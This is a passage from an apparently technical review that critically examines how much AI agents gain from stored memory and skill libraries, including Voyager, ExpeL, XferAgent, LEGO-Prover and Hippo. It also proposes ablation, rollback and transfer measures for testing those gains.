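The full agent's lead shrinks from 18.7 points to 9.8. By failing at the new task, the agent could also have learned about half of what it had learned from other tasks. Whether that matters depends on whether the job allows retries. An agent that sends emails to customers, for example, has to get them right the first time.

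### Taking insights from HotpotQA to FEVER

Zhao and colleagues tested whether insights from HotpotQA help with a different kind of task, FEVER, in which an agent decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information. GPT-4 first condensed the insights into a paragraph of advice for FEVER, using a few example FEVER tasks as a guide. The agent had no successes on FEVER to recall, so it used fixed human-written examples, and the test measures the effect of the insights alone.

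The success rate was 63% for ReAct and 70% with the adapted insights. When GPT-4 adapted the insights without seeing example tasks, the rate was 65%, with a standard error of 1.7 points. So 5 of the 7 points gained over ReAct depended on showing GPT-4 examples of the new task.

There was no version in which GPT-4 wrote advice from the FEVER examples alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the HotpotQA insights. Some of the adapted advice, such as the reminder of the three possible verdicts, can't have come from HotpotQA. The prompt also tells the agent that it must follow the advice, an instruction ReAct did not have. In the earlier test, insights from the initial examples did not improve results on HotpotQA. This makes it less likely that GPT-4 could have produced the whole gain unaided, but that test used a different benchmark.

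The two benchmarks are also quite similar. In both, the agent searches Wikipedia with the same tools and the same limit of seven steps, and much of the advice is about how to rephrase a search. I expect a smaller gain between tasks that don't share tools.

### Retrieved experience in Evo-Memory

Later researchers have kept the recall of past attempts but often dropped the insights. *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) turned ten existing sets of tasks into streams and compared more than ten kinds of memory on them. It introduced ExpRAG, an agent that saves each finished task with its result and retrieves the four most similar ones for the next task. This is close to ExpeL with recalled examples only. A simpler agent, ExpRecent, keeps condensed records of its latest tasks. A more complex one, ReMem, can also discard retrieved memories during a task if it finds them unhelpful.

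The table shows success rates on ALFWorld and the average for four interactive environments, including ALFWorld:

| Agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ALFWorld | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, average | Gemini 2.5 Flash, ALFWorld | Gemini 2.5 Flash, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Baseline" | 18% | 24% | 12% | 27% |
| "History" | 50% | 49% | 28% | 30% |
| ReAct | 51% | 57% | 24% | 32% |
| ExpRecent | 66% | 58% | 37% | 39% |
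| ExpRAG | 74% | 63% | 59% | 46% |
| ReMem | 92% | 78% | 66% | 50% |

It isn't clear which of these agents is the fresh instance, because Wei and colleagues don't explain what the "Baseline" and "History" agents had in their prompts. ReAct is probably the closest because it sees only the current task, but it may differ from ExpRAG in more than its memory.

The choice of baseline greatly affects the measured gain. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet on ALFWorld, ExpRAG's gain is 56 points over "Baseline" and 23 over ReAct. Averaged over the four environments, it is 39 points over "Baseline" and 6 over ReAct. A reported gain is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper says exactly what the agent without memory could see.

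Wei and colleagues tested storing the agent's failures as well as its successes, but they did not remove stores separately, so each store's effect can't be measured as it can in ExpeL. When failures were included, ExpRAG's score with Gemini 2.5 Flash on ALFWorld fell from 59% to 25%, about the same as ReAct's. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rose slightly on ALFWorld, from 74% to 76%, but fell from 46% to 27% on ScienceWorld. This supports ExpeL's design, in which the agent uses failures to write insights but recalls only successes as examples.

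Their results also fit the random-example control. ReMem gained more over "History" on sets of more similar tasks, and the correlation between gain and similarity was 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These correlations come from only about ten sets of tasks, but they make sense, since an agent can't recall a relevant success if it has never done a similar task.

### Local and shared experience in XferAgent

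The same four-way calculation works for stores that differ in whose work they record. In *XferAgent*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a local store of its own experience and access to a shared store with contributions from other agents. Before an experience enters the shared store, the system removes the original task and the answer. A company with several coding agents could use the calculation to test whether each one needs its own notes or could use a common set.

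In the main test, the agents built their stores on 165 GAIA tasks, and the researchers froze the stores before testing the system on 301 others. The model was GPT-5.6 Luna. When Li and colleagues removed each store in turn, they did not include a run with neither. But their main results contain a true no-memory run with the same model and tasks, so the table can be completed:

| Stores available | Accuracy | Tasks solved |
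|---|---|---|
| Neither | 48.17% | 145 |
| Local experience only | 46.84% | 141 |
| Shared experience only | 50.83% | 153 |
| Both | 52.16% | 157 |

interaction = 157 − 141 − 153 + 145 = +8 tasks

Compared with having no memory, the agent did slightly worse with local experience alone and solved eight more tasks with shared experience alone. With both, it solved twelve more, a larger gain than the two separate effects added together. The run with no memory was needed to see that local experience alone did harm.

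Removing the shared store lowered the score by 16 tasks, while removing the local store lowered it by 4. These results suggest that shared experience contributed more, although Li and colleagues conclude that local experience did.

All of these differences may be mostly chance. In a separate test on 45 tasks, the researchers varied several settings, two of which had no effect on which memories the agent received. Accuracy with those two changes was still 7 to 11 points lower than with the default settings. Random variation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so differences of that size on 45 tasks correspond to roughly 3 to 4 points on 301, and the whole gain from both stores was 4 points.

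As in ExpeL, how the agent chooses its memories seems to matter as much as having them. XferAgent normally gives priority to experiences that were in the prompt when earlier tasks went well. Without this ranking, accuracy fell to 48.17%, the same score as with no memory. The five other memory systems in the comparison all scored below that, and LightMem was lowest at 41.86%.

XferAgent was also tested on ALFWorld, where memory has much less room to help than it did in 2023. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, the agent solved 84.7% of the tasks without memory and 88.7% with it. This gain of 4 points is about a fifth of ExpeL's 19. The normalised gain, which divides the gain by the largest gain possible, is 4.0/15.3, or 26%, compared with 19/60, or 32%, for ExpeL. The comparison is rough because the models and the sets of tasks differ, but it suggests that the smaller gain is largely due to the stronger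 starting point.

Two further experiments show rising scores without a matching fresh agent for comparison. In one, agents worked through the same 165 GAIA tasks three times, and the share solved at least once rose from 56.36% after the first pass to 67.88% after the second and 74.55% after the third. The agent without memory solved 52.12%, but it had only one pass. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison doesn't control for repeated attempts, a problem that Reflexion's cumulative curve shares.

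In the other experiment, one agent answered 60 held-out questions using a shared store built by two, four or eight agents. Its average accuracy over the three difficulty levels was 40.4% with the store built by two agents, 47.2% with four and 55.0% with eight. The agent's local store stayed the same, so any real improvement came from the shared one. However, the experiment had no run without memory. Eight agents also had four times as much experience as two, so the benefit might come from the extra experience rather than the number of agents. The hardest level had only 13 questions but counted for a third of the average, so a single answer there could move the average by 2.6 points.

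## Voyager: removing the skill library

Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, keeps a skill library of programs it can run again, whereas ExpeL keeps its experience as text, which the model can follow or ignore. In *VOYAGER*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) tested the agent with and without the library, and also gave the library to a different agent. The library made Voyager much faster at new tasks but hardly changed how often it succeeded.

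Minecraft suits this kind of test because later tasks depend on earlier ones. A player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron and an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds. An agent that has saved a program for each step shouldn't have to work out that step again.

### How Voyager writes, checks and stores a program

The agent repeats a cycle of five steps:

1. GPT-4 proposes the next task, based on what the agent is carrying, what is nearby, and which tasks it has completed or failed. Wang and colleagues call this the *automatic curriculum*.
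2. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript program for the task. Its prompt includes basic commands, such as one for mining a block, and five programs from the library.
3. The scaffold runs the program in the game and returns error messages and progress reports, for example that the agent needs two more planks before it can make sticks.
4. A second instance of GPT-4 looks at the agent's state and judges whether it has done the task. If it hasn't, this critic suggests a change and GPT-4 revises the program. After four failed rounds the agent moves on to another task.
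5. If the critic accepts the result, GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the program, and the scaffold stores the program under that description.

To find old programs, the scaffold converts each program's description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For a new task, GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for doing it. The scaffold combines the suggestion with feedback from the game and retrieves the five programs whose descriptions match best. Wang and colleagues checked 309 retrievals. The right program came first 80.2% of the time and was among the five 96.5% of the time.

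Stored programs can call one another, so the agent can build long procedures out of short ones that already work. For example, one program smelts five pieces of raw iron and calls another program to make a furnace if the agent has none.

### Four unseen tasks

To test the finished library, Wang and colleagues emptied each agent's inventory, put it in a new world and asked it to obtain a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. Each agent had three attempts at each item, with at most 50 *prompting iterations* (rounds of writing or revising a program) per attempt.

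None of the four items appears in the published lists of what Voyager collected in its three exploration runs, so they seem to be held-out tasks. But the lists do include similar items, such as an iron pickaxe, a diamond sword, a bucket of water and a clock. One stored program fills a bucket with water, and an agent could adapt it for lava fairly easily.

The table gives the average number of iterations, with the number of successful attempts in brackets:

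| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | – (0/3) | – (0/3) | – (0/3) | – (0/3) |
| Reflexion | – (0/3) | – (0/3) | – (0/3) | – (0/3) |
| AutoGPT | – (0/3) | – (0/3) | – (0/3) | – (0/3) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1/3) | 30 (1/3) | – (0/3) | 30 (2/3) |
| Voyager without library | 36 (2/3) | 30 ± 9 (3/3) | 27 ± 9 (3/3) | 26 ± 3 (3/3) |
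| Voyager | 19 ± 3 (3/3) | 18 ± 7 (3/3) | 21 ± 5 (3/3) | 18 ± 2 (3/3) |

Voyager succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts (100%) with its skill library and in 11 of 12 (92%) without it. Even if the library had no effect, a single failure in 24 attempts would have had a 50% chance of occurring in the attempts without it. Normalised gain is no more useful than the success rates this close to the maximum, because one additional diamond pickaxe is enough to bring it to 100%.

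The difference is much clearer in the number of iterations. Averaged over the four tasks, Voyager needed about 30 without its library and 19 with it, or 36% fewer. The success rates differ little because 50 iterations were usually enough for both agents. A limit of 25 would probably have produced a larger gap, since Voyager averaged fewer than 25 iterations on every task with the library and more than 25 on every task without it. Plotting the success rate against the number of iterations would show the difference at every limit.

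Each task was attempted only three times, and the evidence is stronger for some items than for others. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the difference for the compass is 8 iterations with a standard error of about 2. For the lava bucket, it is 6 iterations with a standard error of about 6, which could easily be chance. The diamond pickaxe average of 36 iterations presumably covers only the two successful attempts, since the third never finished. Counting that failure as 50 iterations would raise the average to about 41 and increase the library's advantage.

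Building the library also took iterations. If the library came from a run of 160 iterations, the length of the exploration runs, and saves about 11 iterations per task, the agent would have to do about 15 new tasks to save as many iterations as it used. The number of tasks needed to recover the cost in money could differ, because five retrieved programs make each prompt longer.

### An agent with no library and an agent with an empty one

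Wang and colleagues removed the skill library, so GPT-4 had no stored programs to retrieve when it wrote code. They describe this version in one sentence of their appendix, for an experiment in which the agent explores freely. They give no separate description for the experiment on unseen tasks.

If the procedure was the same in both experiments, the agent without a library was worse off than a fresh instance. GPT-4 divided each unseen task into subgoals. A fresh instance starts with an empty library but can save a program for mining iron during the first subgoal and call it during the third. An agent with no library has to write that program again, because Voyager's prompt tells GPT-4 that the scaffold won't save functions from the previous round.

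Some of the 11 iterations saved may therefore come from being able to store programs during the attempt, and not from what the library already held. A third version, with an empty library that fills up as the agent works, would separate the two effects. Suppose it needed 27 iterations on average:

30 − 19 = (30 − 27) + (27 − 19) = 3 + 8

In that case, 3 of the iterations saved would come from having a working library and 8 from the programs the agent brought with it. Only those 8 would measure what the agent had learned earlier.

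### Why the gain appears late

In the exploration experiment, Voyager starts with an empty library and has 160 iterations to find as many different items as it can. Over three runs it collected 63, 58 and 67. AutoGPT, a program that splits a large goal into subgoals and works through them, collected 11, 22 and 25.

Without the skill library, Voyager finds few new items later in the run, while the full agent keeps finding them. Wang and colleagues explain that the library lets the agent build more complex actions out of simpler ones. They give no figure for this effect, but they do for changes to two other parts of the agent. The number of items found fell by 93% when they replaced the automatic curriculum with a random choice of tasks, and by 73% when they removed the critic.

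The agent without a library was not a fresh instance in this experiment either. It kept its inventory, and the curriculum still had a list of completed and failed tasks. That list is also a kind of memory, and it probably helps the agent choose tasks it can manage. The curve therefore measures what the library adds to an agent that still has its other records.

Wang and colleagues also counted how many iterations each agent needed to reach four levels of tool. The numbers in brackets show how many of three runs reached that level within 160 iterations:

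| Agent | Wooden | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | – (0/3) | – (0/3) | – (0/3) | – (0/3) |
| Reflexion | – (0/3) | – (0/3) | – (0/3) | – (0/3) |
| AutoGPT | 92 ± 72 (3/3) | 94 ± 72 (3/3) | 135 ± 103 (3/3) | – (0/3) |
| Voyager without library | 7 ± 2 (3/3) | 9 ± 4 (3/3) | 29 ± 11 (3/3) | – (0/3) |
| Voyager | 6 ± 2 (3/3) | 11 ± 2 (3/3) | 21 ± 7 (3/3) | 102 (1/3) |

At the wooden level the library made almost no difference, and at the stone level Voyager was slightly faster without it. This is expected, because the library contains hardly anything after six iterations. The library saved 8 iterations at the iron level, and only the full agent reached diamond tools, in one run of three. The diamond result is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the discovery curve.

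### Where the 15.3-fold speed-up comes from

The best-known number from this work is that Voyager reached the wooden level 15.3 times faster. It compares Voyager with AutoGPT:

Voyager against AutoGPT: 92 / 6 = 15.3

Voyager against Voyager without its library: 7 / 6 = 1.2

Du confuses the two comparisons. In a passage on why memory matters, he writes that Voyager was 15.3× slower without its skill library and concludes that "the skill library was the performance". Elsewhere in the survey, he describes the 15.3× as Voyager's speed advantage over earlier Minecraft agents, which is much closer to what Wang and colleagues measured.

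The mistake changes the conclusion, because the ratio measures how much better one whole agent was than another. On average, AutoGPT needed 86 more iterations than Voyager to make a wooden tool, but removing Voyager's library added only one. The other 85 must come mostly from other differences between the agents, such as the curriculum and the critic. AutoGPT's average is also very uncertain, since its spread over three runs was 72 iterations.

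### Giving Voyager's library to AutoGPT

Wang and colleagues also ran AutoGPT with Voyager's library on the unseen tasks. It succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts with the library and in none of 12 without it. If the library had no effect, all four successes would occur in the attempts with the library about 5% of the time, so the improvement is probably real.

Transplanting the library into AutoGPT tests whether the stored experience is useful outside the scaffold that produced it, which removing the library from Voyager can't test. Wang and colleagues call the library a "plug-and-play asset", which seems too strong given that AutoGPT succeeded only 4 times in 12 with it. Voyager succeeded 11 times without the library, so most of its success on these tasks came from other parts of its scaffold.

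The four results fit the interaction formula from ExpeL, with the scaffold in place of one of the stores:

12 − 11 − 4 + 0 = −3

The library added four successes for AutoGPT and one for Voyager, but Voyager could have gained at most one from any library. The difference of −3 may therefore reflect only that limit, rather than overlap between the library and what Voyager's scaffold already did.

Another possible explanation for AutoGPT's improvement is that it learned the JavaScript commands for controlling the game from the stored programs, which are all working examples, without reusing any of their procedures. A tester could check this by giving AutoGPT the same number of working programs for irrelevant tasks, the skill-library equivalent of filler memory. If AutoGPT still succeeded four times, the procedures in the retrieved programs would matter less than the examples of commands.

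A company that plans to move its coding agent to a new scaffold could do its own transplant test by running the agent in the new scaffold, once with the old skill library and once with an empty one. How much the library helped the old agent is only a rough guide to the result.

### Lemmas that the prover never used twice

A gain from the skill library doesn't prove that the agent reuses the programs stored in it. The programs might help as examples, or the method that builds the library might improve the work in some other way. To find out, someone has to check whether the stored programs appear in what the agent wrote.

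Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, did this for two systems that solve mathematical problems. The first, LEGO-Prover, turns ordinary proofs into formal ones that the program Isabelle can check. It also stores lemmas, small proved statements that should be useful in other proofs. Its designers reported higher accuracy and attributed the improvement to this growing library.

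The system had learned more than 20,000 lemmas. In the published logs, only 1,233 of them were in the prompt when the system solved a problem. Only one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. A search by name, which allowed for small changes in the text, found only six lemmas that the system had reused.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then gave each problem a separate database, so that no lemma could pass from one problem to another. On 12 problems, this version solved only one fewer than the original. The test was small, which also gave the library less chance to help. But the design is good because it removed only the sharing of lemmas between problems, and the system could still propose and repair them within each problem.

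The second system, TroVE, writes Python programs to solve mathematical word problems and saves helper functions in a library. For each problem, it generates 15 candidate solutions: five that don't use the library, five that create a new function and five that import a stored one. It then picks the most common answer. Over 3,201 test questions, TroVE learned 15 functions. It reused two of them a total of three times in correct solutions. One function checks whether a number is prime, and the other checks whether a number is a perfect square.

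When the researchers turned off importing but kept 15 candidates per problem, accuracy on number theory rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. The version that couldn't reuse anything did better in three of the four subjects tested. In this case, the library took up attempts that the system could have used for new solutions.

A follow-up paper, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), distinguishes *use* from *reuse*. A lemma counts as used if it appears in one proof, and as reused if it appears in at least two. With GPT-4o-mini, LEGO-Prover found 189 proofs over three runs, and 13 of them contained a retrieved lemma word for word. The model could therefore copy from its library, but no lemma appeared word for word in a second proof. One lemma's name appeared in a second proof, in a faulty step that the system's error correction replaced.

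LEGO-Prover's designers had argued that lemmas can also help as reference examples. To test this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues measured how much of each lemma's text would have to change for it to appear in a proof. Retrieved lemmas resembled individual proofs more closely than unretrieved ones did. That advantage disappeared when the researchers required a lemma to resemble two different proofs. The lemmas were apparently too specific to help with more than one problem.

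### What the library cost

If the library wasn't reused, something else must have raised LEGO-Prover's score. One part of the system writes proofs while another works on lemmas in parallel, and the original comparison counted only the attempts at proofs. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues estimated that each attempt cost about 6 times as much as one by a simpler prover, Draft-Sketch-Prove, and 14 times as much with the model o3-mini. They then compared the two provers on equal budgets:

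| Model and share of the test problems | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, one fifth | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini, one tenth | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

With GPT-4o, LEGO-Prover led the simpler prover by 6.2 points when both had 50 attempts, but by only 0.7 when it was limited to nine attempts so that their costs matched. With o3-mini, matching the costs turned an 8.4-point lead into a 4.1-point deficit. A library might need time to become useful, so the researchers also let the simpler prover continue until it had spent about as much as LEGO-Prover did in its full run. The simpler prover matched or beat LEGO-Prover in every such comparison they could afford to run.

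These results don't show that Voyager's library went unused. Minecraft tasks share many steps, and at least some of Voyager's programs call others, whereas Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the word problems they used have too little in common for stored functions to help. But Voyager's tables don't show how many of the saved iterations came from calling an old program. A tester could count these from the agent's code. For the coding agent, the tester would count how many of its scripts the agent ran during the test, how many it ran in at least two tasks, and how often the results ended up in the finished work.

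Removing a library together with other parts leaves the same uncertainty. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that write programs for robots. One of these agents, ASPIRE, succeeded in 14% of simulated tasks without its execution engine and skill library, and in 62% with both. The engine records what the robot perceived and did, shows the model images from before and after each action, and reruns repaired programs. A fresh instance could do all of this too, so only a run with the engine and an empty library could show how much of the 48-point difference came from stored experience.

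### Skills that people write and skills that agents write

In newer agents, a skill is often a document with instructions, sometimes with scripts attached. Either people or agents can write these documents, and those written by people give very different results from those written by agents.

*SkillsBench* (2026) compares agents that have no skills with the same agents using skills curated by people. Over 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and scaffold, the curated skills raised performance by 16.6 points on average, with gains for individual combinations ranging from 4.1 to 25.7 points. These agents can clearly benefit from good skills, but because people curated the skills, the gain doesn't measure what the agents learned in use.

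An earlier version of the benchmark also had agents write their own skills. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports the results for 86 tasks and seven combinations of model and scaffold. Agents scored 1.3 points lower with self-written skills than with none. Curated skills also lowered scores on 16 of 84 tasks, in one case by 39.3 points, which their average does not show. The largest drops came on tasks that the model already did well, where the skill gave conflicting advice.

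The −1.3-point change may not apply to a skill library built over three months. How much a skill helps depends largely on whether the agent practised the work before writing it. In ExpeL, GPT-4's insights helped only when they came from new practice. An agent that writes instructions for work it has never done can add little to the information already in its model.

Even a good skill helps only if the agent loads it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reran 84 SkillsBench tasks, three times in each condition. In the easiest condition, the prompt told the agent to load all the curated skills. In the next, the agent decided for itself whether and when to load them. In a third, the agent had irrelevant skills from a collection of 34,000 as well as the curated ones. The right skills were available in all three conditions, but performance fell substantially from one to the next.

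When an agent keeps adding to its own library, each new skill may distract it on tasks where the skill doesn't apply. A tester can separate the quality of the skills from the agent's ability to choose among them by adding a run where the prompt names the relevant skills. If the agent does much better in that run, the skills are good but the agent is poor at finding them.

### Keeping the history without the skills

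*ContinualSkillBench* tests skills that agents write from experience. It has five streams of 100 tasks, in healthcare, law, mathematics, finance and office work. After each task the agent receives feedback and may create or revise skills. The baseline agent starts every task with no history and no skills, so it is a fresh instance in the strict sense.

The agent that kept its experience had a higher average score than the agent without it in 14 of 15 combinations of model and subject, counting only tasks where both produced a valid answer. The average gain was 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was largest in healthcare (0.149) and smallest in mathematics (0.052).

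But the agents with experience kept their earlier context and feedback as well as their skills. The researchers therefore added a third condition for GPT-5.3-Codex in law, finance and healthcare. This agent worked through the same stream with the same feedback but couldn't write any skills. The fresh agent scored 0.466, the one with only its history 0.605, and the one that also wrote skills 0.602. The gain splits like this:

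0.602 − 0.466 = (0.602 − 0.605) + (0.605 − 0.466) = −0.003 + 0.139

On average, the whole gain came from the history and feedback, and the skills added nothing. With only the fresh agent for comparison, the skill library would have appeared to add 0.136.

The average again combines opposite effects. On healthcare tasks checked by a program, skills raised the score from 0.250 to 0.500, and they also helped with exact answers in law and finance. On open-ended answers, which a language model grades against a list of criteria, the agent did better without skills in all three subjects. The researchers suggest that skills help where the output must follow strict rules, but can make an agent follow the criteria of earlier tasks too closely.

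The stream is also short enough that an agent can benefit from its recent history. A coding agent can't fit three months of work into a prompt, so its skills may help more than these results suggest. Testing that would require withholding the skills after the old conversations are no longer available.

A larger library isn't evidence of more learning, either. GPT-4o ended with 384 skills across the five subjects and GPT-5.3-Codex with 205, but GPT-4o used its skills less often. It tended to write a new, narrow skill where GPT-5.3-Codex combined several experiences into a single skill.

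*SkillLearnBench* (2026) takes a narrower approach. According to *ContinualSkillBench*, it has agents write skills from a few examples of a task and then tests them on further examples of the same task. A gain would show that a skill works for the task it came from, but a skill library used in a job with varied work also needs to help with other tasks.

### How choosing the best library inflates the gain

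An agent that practises five times will end up with five different libraries. Voyager's three exploration runs also produced different libraries, and only one run reached diamond tools. If researchers test all the libraries and report only the best result, part of the gain will come from choosing the best library.

Suppose the coding agent builds five skill libraries in separate practice runs. A fresh instance completes 55% of the test tasks, and each library would raise that to 60% over many repetitions, so the real gain is 5 points. Each test has random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. For five independent, normally distributed scores, the highest is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean:

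expected best score = 60 + 1.16 × 4 = 64.6

The reported gain would be 9.6 points on average, almost twice the real gain. If the libraries were worthless and all five true scores were 55%, the best would still appear to add 4.6 points. This overestimate grows with the number of libraries and the noise in the test, so it is worst when the test has few tasks and each library gets only one run.

Some libraries are better than others, and a company has good reason to pick the best one. The tester can allow for this by choosing the library on one set of tasks and measuring its gain on another, since luck on the first set won't carry over to the second. The tester should also count the cost of all five runs and report the average gain for all five libraries, which is what another company could expect from a single practice run. Li and colleagues note that reports on robot programs rarely state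 the cost or the variation between runs, and without those figures a reader can't tell a typical library from a lucky one.

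## Using dated snapshots to find when a gain appeared or was lost

An agent's notes and scripts change from day to day, but the comparisons so far test only a single day's version. A company may also want to know when a gain appeared, because the date narrows down which of several hundred notes and scripts produced it. If the agent has got worse, the company needs the date to choose which earlier copy of the stores to restore. A tester who has saved a copy every night can run the agent with the old copies today and compare the scores. Each dated copy is a *snapshot*, and running the agent with an earlier one is a *rollback*.

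Nobody seems to have published a case where testers used this method to date a gain by an agent in everyday use. Researchers have tested snapshots at intervals during experiments, and *ChronoMem* (2026) describes software that saves and restores versions of an agent's memory. These partial results support the full procedure, from saving the snapshots to confirming a date, but it is still a proposal.

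### What to save, and how to run an old copy

A snapshot must contain everything that affects what the agent retrieves. For the coding agent, that means the notes, the scripts, the search index and any record the scaffold uses to rank memories. XferAgent's gain, for example, depended on such a record. The tester should also write down the model, prompts and scaffold version the agent used on each date.

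One snapshot a night should be enough for most agents, with an extra one before any job that reorganises the memory. The test then goes like this:

1. Copy the whole series of snapshots before restoring any of them. When someone restores an old version in ChronoMem, the software removes all later versions to keep the history in a single line. This is fine for undoing a mistake, but a tester could lose the snapshots that still need testing.
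2. Restore one snapshot, including its index, in a clean workspace.
3. Block writing to the stores. Otherwise the snapshot from day 30 will contain new notes after its first test.
4. Give the agent the same test tasks, model version, scaffold and repository files as for every other snapshot.
5. Repeat the test several times in random order, in case the provider's service changes, and include a fresh instance.

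The test tasks have to be new to every snapshot, so the tester should use bugs that users reported after the last snapshot was taken. If the agent had fixed one of the test bugs on day 41, its score could rise in that day's snapshot simply because the fix was stored in memory.

Old notes also may not match the version of the repository the tester chooses. Suppose the project's database was renamed on day 50. A note from day 30 with the old name was correct when the agent wrote it, but it will mislead the agent in today's repository. The tester should report which version the test used. Repeating a few tests with an older version can show whether a note was wrong from the start or went out of date.

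Looking for the date in the agent's daily success rate would take less work than testing snapshots, but that rate also depends on how hard each day's work was. In *Is One Score Enough?*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran eight versions of memory with each of two models on the same 911 programming questions in the same order. In 12 of the 16 runs, the running average was lowest at about the same point, halfway through. The questions just before that point were probably harder, since so many different memories are unlikely to have failed together.

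### A table of scores by snapshot and task

Researchers in continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another, already have a way to record such results. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) describes an evaluation in which a model learns T tasks in order. After each task, the researchers test the model on all T tasks, including those it hasn't reached yet. They record the scores in a table R, where R(i, j) is the score on task j after the model has learned task i.

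Lopez-Paz and Ranzato studied neural networks whose weights change, but the same table works for an agent whose stores change. Suppose the coding agent mostly fixed login bugs in its first month, report bugs in its second and payment bugs in its third. The tester runs three monthly snapshots and a fresh instance on new bugs of each kind, with these invented scores:

| Stores | Login bugs | Report bugs | Payment bugs |
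|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh instance | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| After month 1 | 70% | 58% | 60% |
| After month 2 | 66% | 72% | 65% |
| After month 3 | 58% | 70% | 75% |

Three measures summarise the table. The first is the average score at the end:

average accuracy = (58 + 70 + 75) / 3 = 67.7

*Backward transfer* is the effect of later learning on earlier tasks. It compares the final score on each task with the score just after the model learned that task, leaving out the last task:

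backward transfer = [(58 − 70) + (70 − 72)] / 2 = −7

*Forward transfer* is the effect of earlier learning on tasks still to come. It compares the score on each task just before the model learns it with the score of an untrained network. For an agent, the fresh instance takes the place of the untrained network:

forward transfer = [(58 − 55) + (65 − 60)] / 2 = +4

The agent ends 12.7 points above the fresh instance's average of 55%, but it has lost 12 of the 20 points it once gained on login bugs. A comparison on the last day alone would not show that loss. Each column, read downwards, is a learning curve, and Lopez-Paz and Ranzato note that testing more often adds rows and makes the curves more detailed.

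*When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) applied these measures to agents with fixed weights and a growing memory. In BabyAI, a simple grid world, an agent first did 200 varied tasks, such as picking up an object or opening a door, and then 200 tasks that all involved finding an object. When each insight was stored as a separate memory entry, the agent's score on the varied tasks fell by 10 points after it learned the object-finding tasks.

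The agent still had all its old insights, but it had added so many similar ones about searching the grid that it often retrieved those instead. When the researchers stored all the insights from one task as a single entry, the score on the first kind of task didn't change. Across all the memory designs, task orders and environments they tested, later tasks changed scores on earlier ones by between −10 and +4 points. They had only two runs per condition and 100 test tasks in each, so the smaller effects could be chance.

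The same design had a forward transfer of +15 points, but its agent still did slightly worse than one with no memory. Hu and colleagues compared an agent that had learned both kinds of task, which scored 47% on finding objects, with an agent that had learned only to find objects, which scored 32%. An agent with no memory scored 49%. So the earlier experience made a harmful memory much less harmful. Including a row for the fresh instance keeps readers from mistaking the +15 points for an improvement over having no memory.

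Dong and colleagues apply backward transfer to single tasks. They retest an old task with the memory the agent had t tasks later and compare the result with the original attempt. They also measure *forgetting*, the best result on that task so far minus the latest one. If an agent fails a task, solves it when retested ten tasks later and fails it again after fifty, its backward transfer is 0 because the first and last results are the same, but its forgetting is 1 because its memory was once good enough to solve the task.

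Forgetting generally increased with the time between tests, but some of this increase could come from the measure. Suppose an agent's memory never changes and it solves a task half the time. With two tests, its best result will be better than its latest one 25% of the time, and with five tests, 47% of the time. Dong and colleagues ran one of their models at a temperature of 0.7, so its answers would have varied even with the same memory. Testing an agent without memory the same number of times would show how much of the apparent forgetting comes from chance.

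### How a memory can help at first and do harm later

In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 450 software tasks in a fixed order to agents that used GPT-5.6 Sol. At intervals, the researchers tested each agent's current memory on the first 50 tasks and on 50 unseen ones, without letting the tests change the memory.

Two of the memory systems kept adding entries without merging or deleting old ones. ReasoningBank stores lessons from both successes and failures, and Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) stores routines that worked. Agents using either system at first did better than an agent without memory and later did worse, on both old and unseen tasks, though the drop below that agent came sooner on unseen tasks. A tester who compared either agent with a fresh instance only once could have found a gain or a loss, depending on the date.

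The researchers' own system, Hippo, makes eight attempts at each task and compares them to write a lesson. It then checks the lesson against related entries, drops duplicates, and replaces old advice that conflicts with it. After 400 tasks, the scores were:

| Memory | Entries | First 50 tasks | Unseen 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippo | 83 | 86% | 82% |
| Hippo without merging or deleting | Not reported | 72% | 66% |
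| Better of AWM and ReasoningBank | 270 and 665 | 62% | 60% |

Merging raised Hippo's score by 14 points and deleting raised it by 16, or seven and eight tasks out of 50. To explain why the other memories became harmful, Song and colleagues suggest that new entries may have crowded out useful old ones and that the agents may have kept retrieving wrong lessons. They didn't test these explanations separately, and they used only one task order.

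Giving the model more freedom to change its memory can lower its success rate. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, an agent without memory succeeded 64.2% of the time. Hippo scored 70.1% when it only added entries and 72.9% when it could also delete them. It scored 54.6% when it could repeatedly edit and merge existing entries.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that lost its gain from memory in a single step. The agent used Dynamic Cheatsheet, which had the model rewrite its whole memory at every step. After 60 steps on AppWorld, the memory contained 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. After the next step, the memory contained 122 tokens and accuracy was 57.1%. The model scored 63.7% without any adaptation, so one rewrite turned a gain of 3.0 points into a loss of 6.6.

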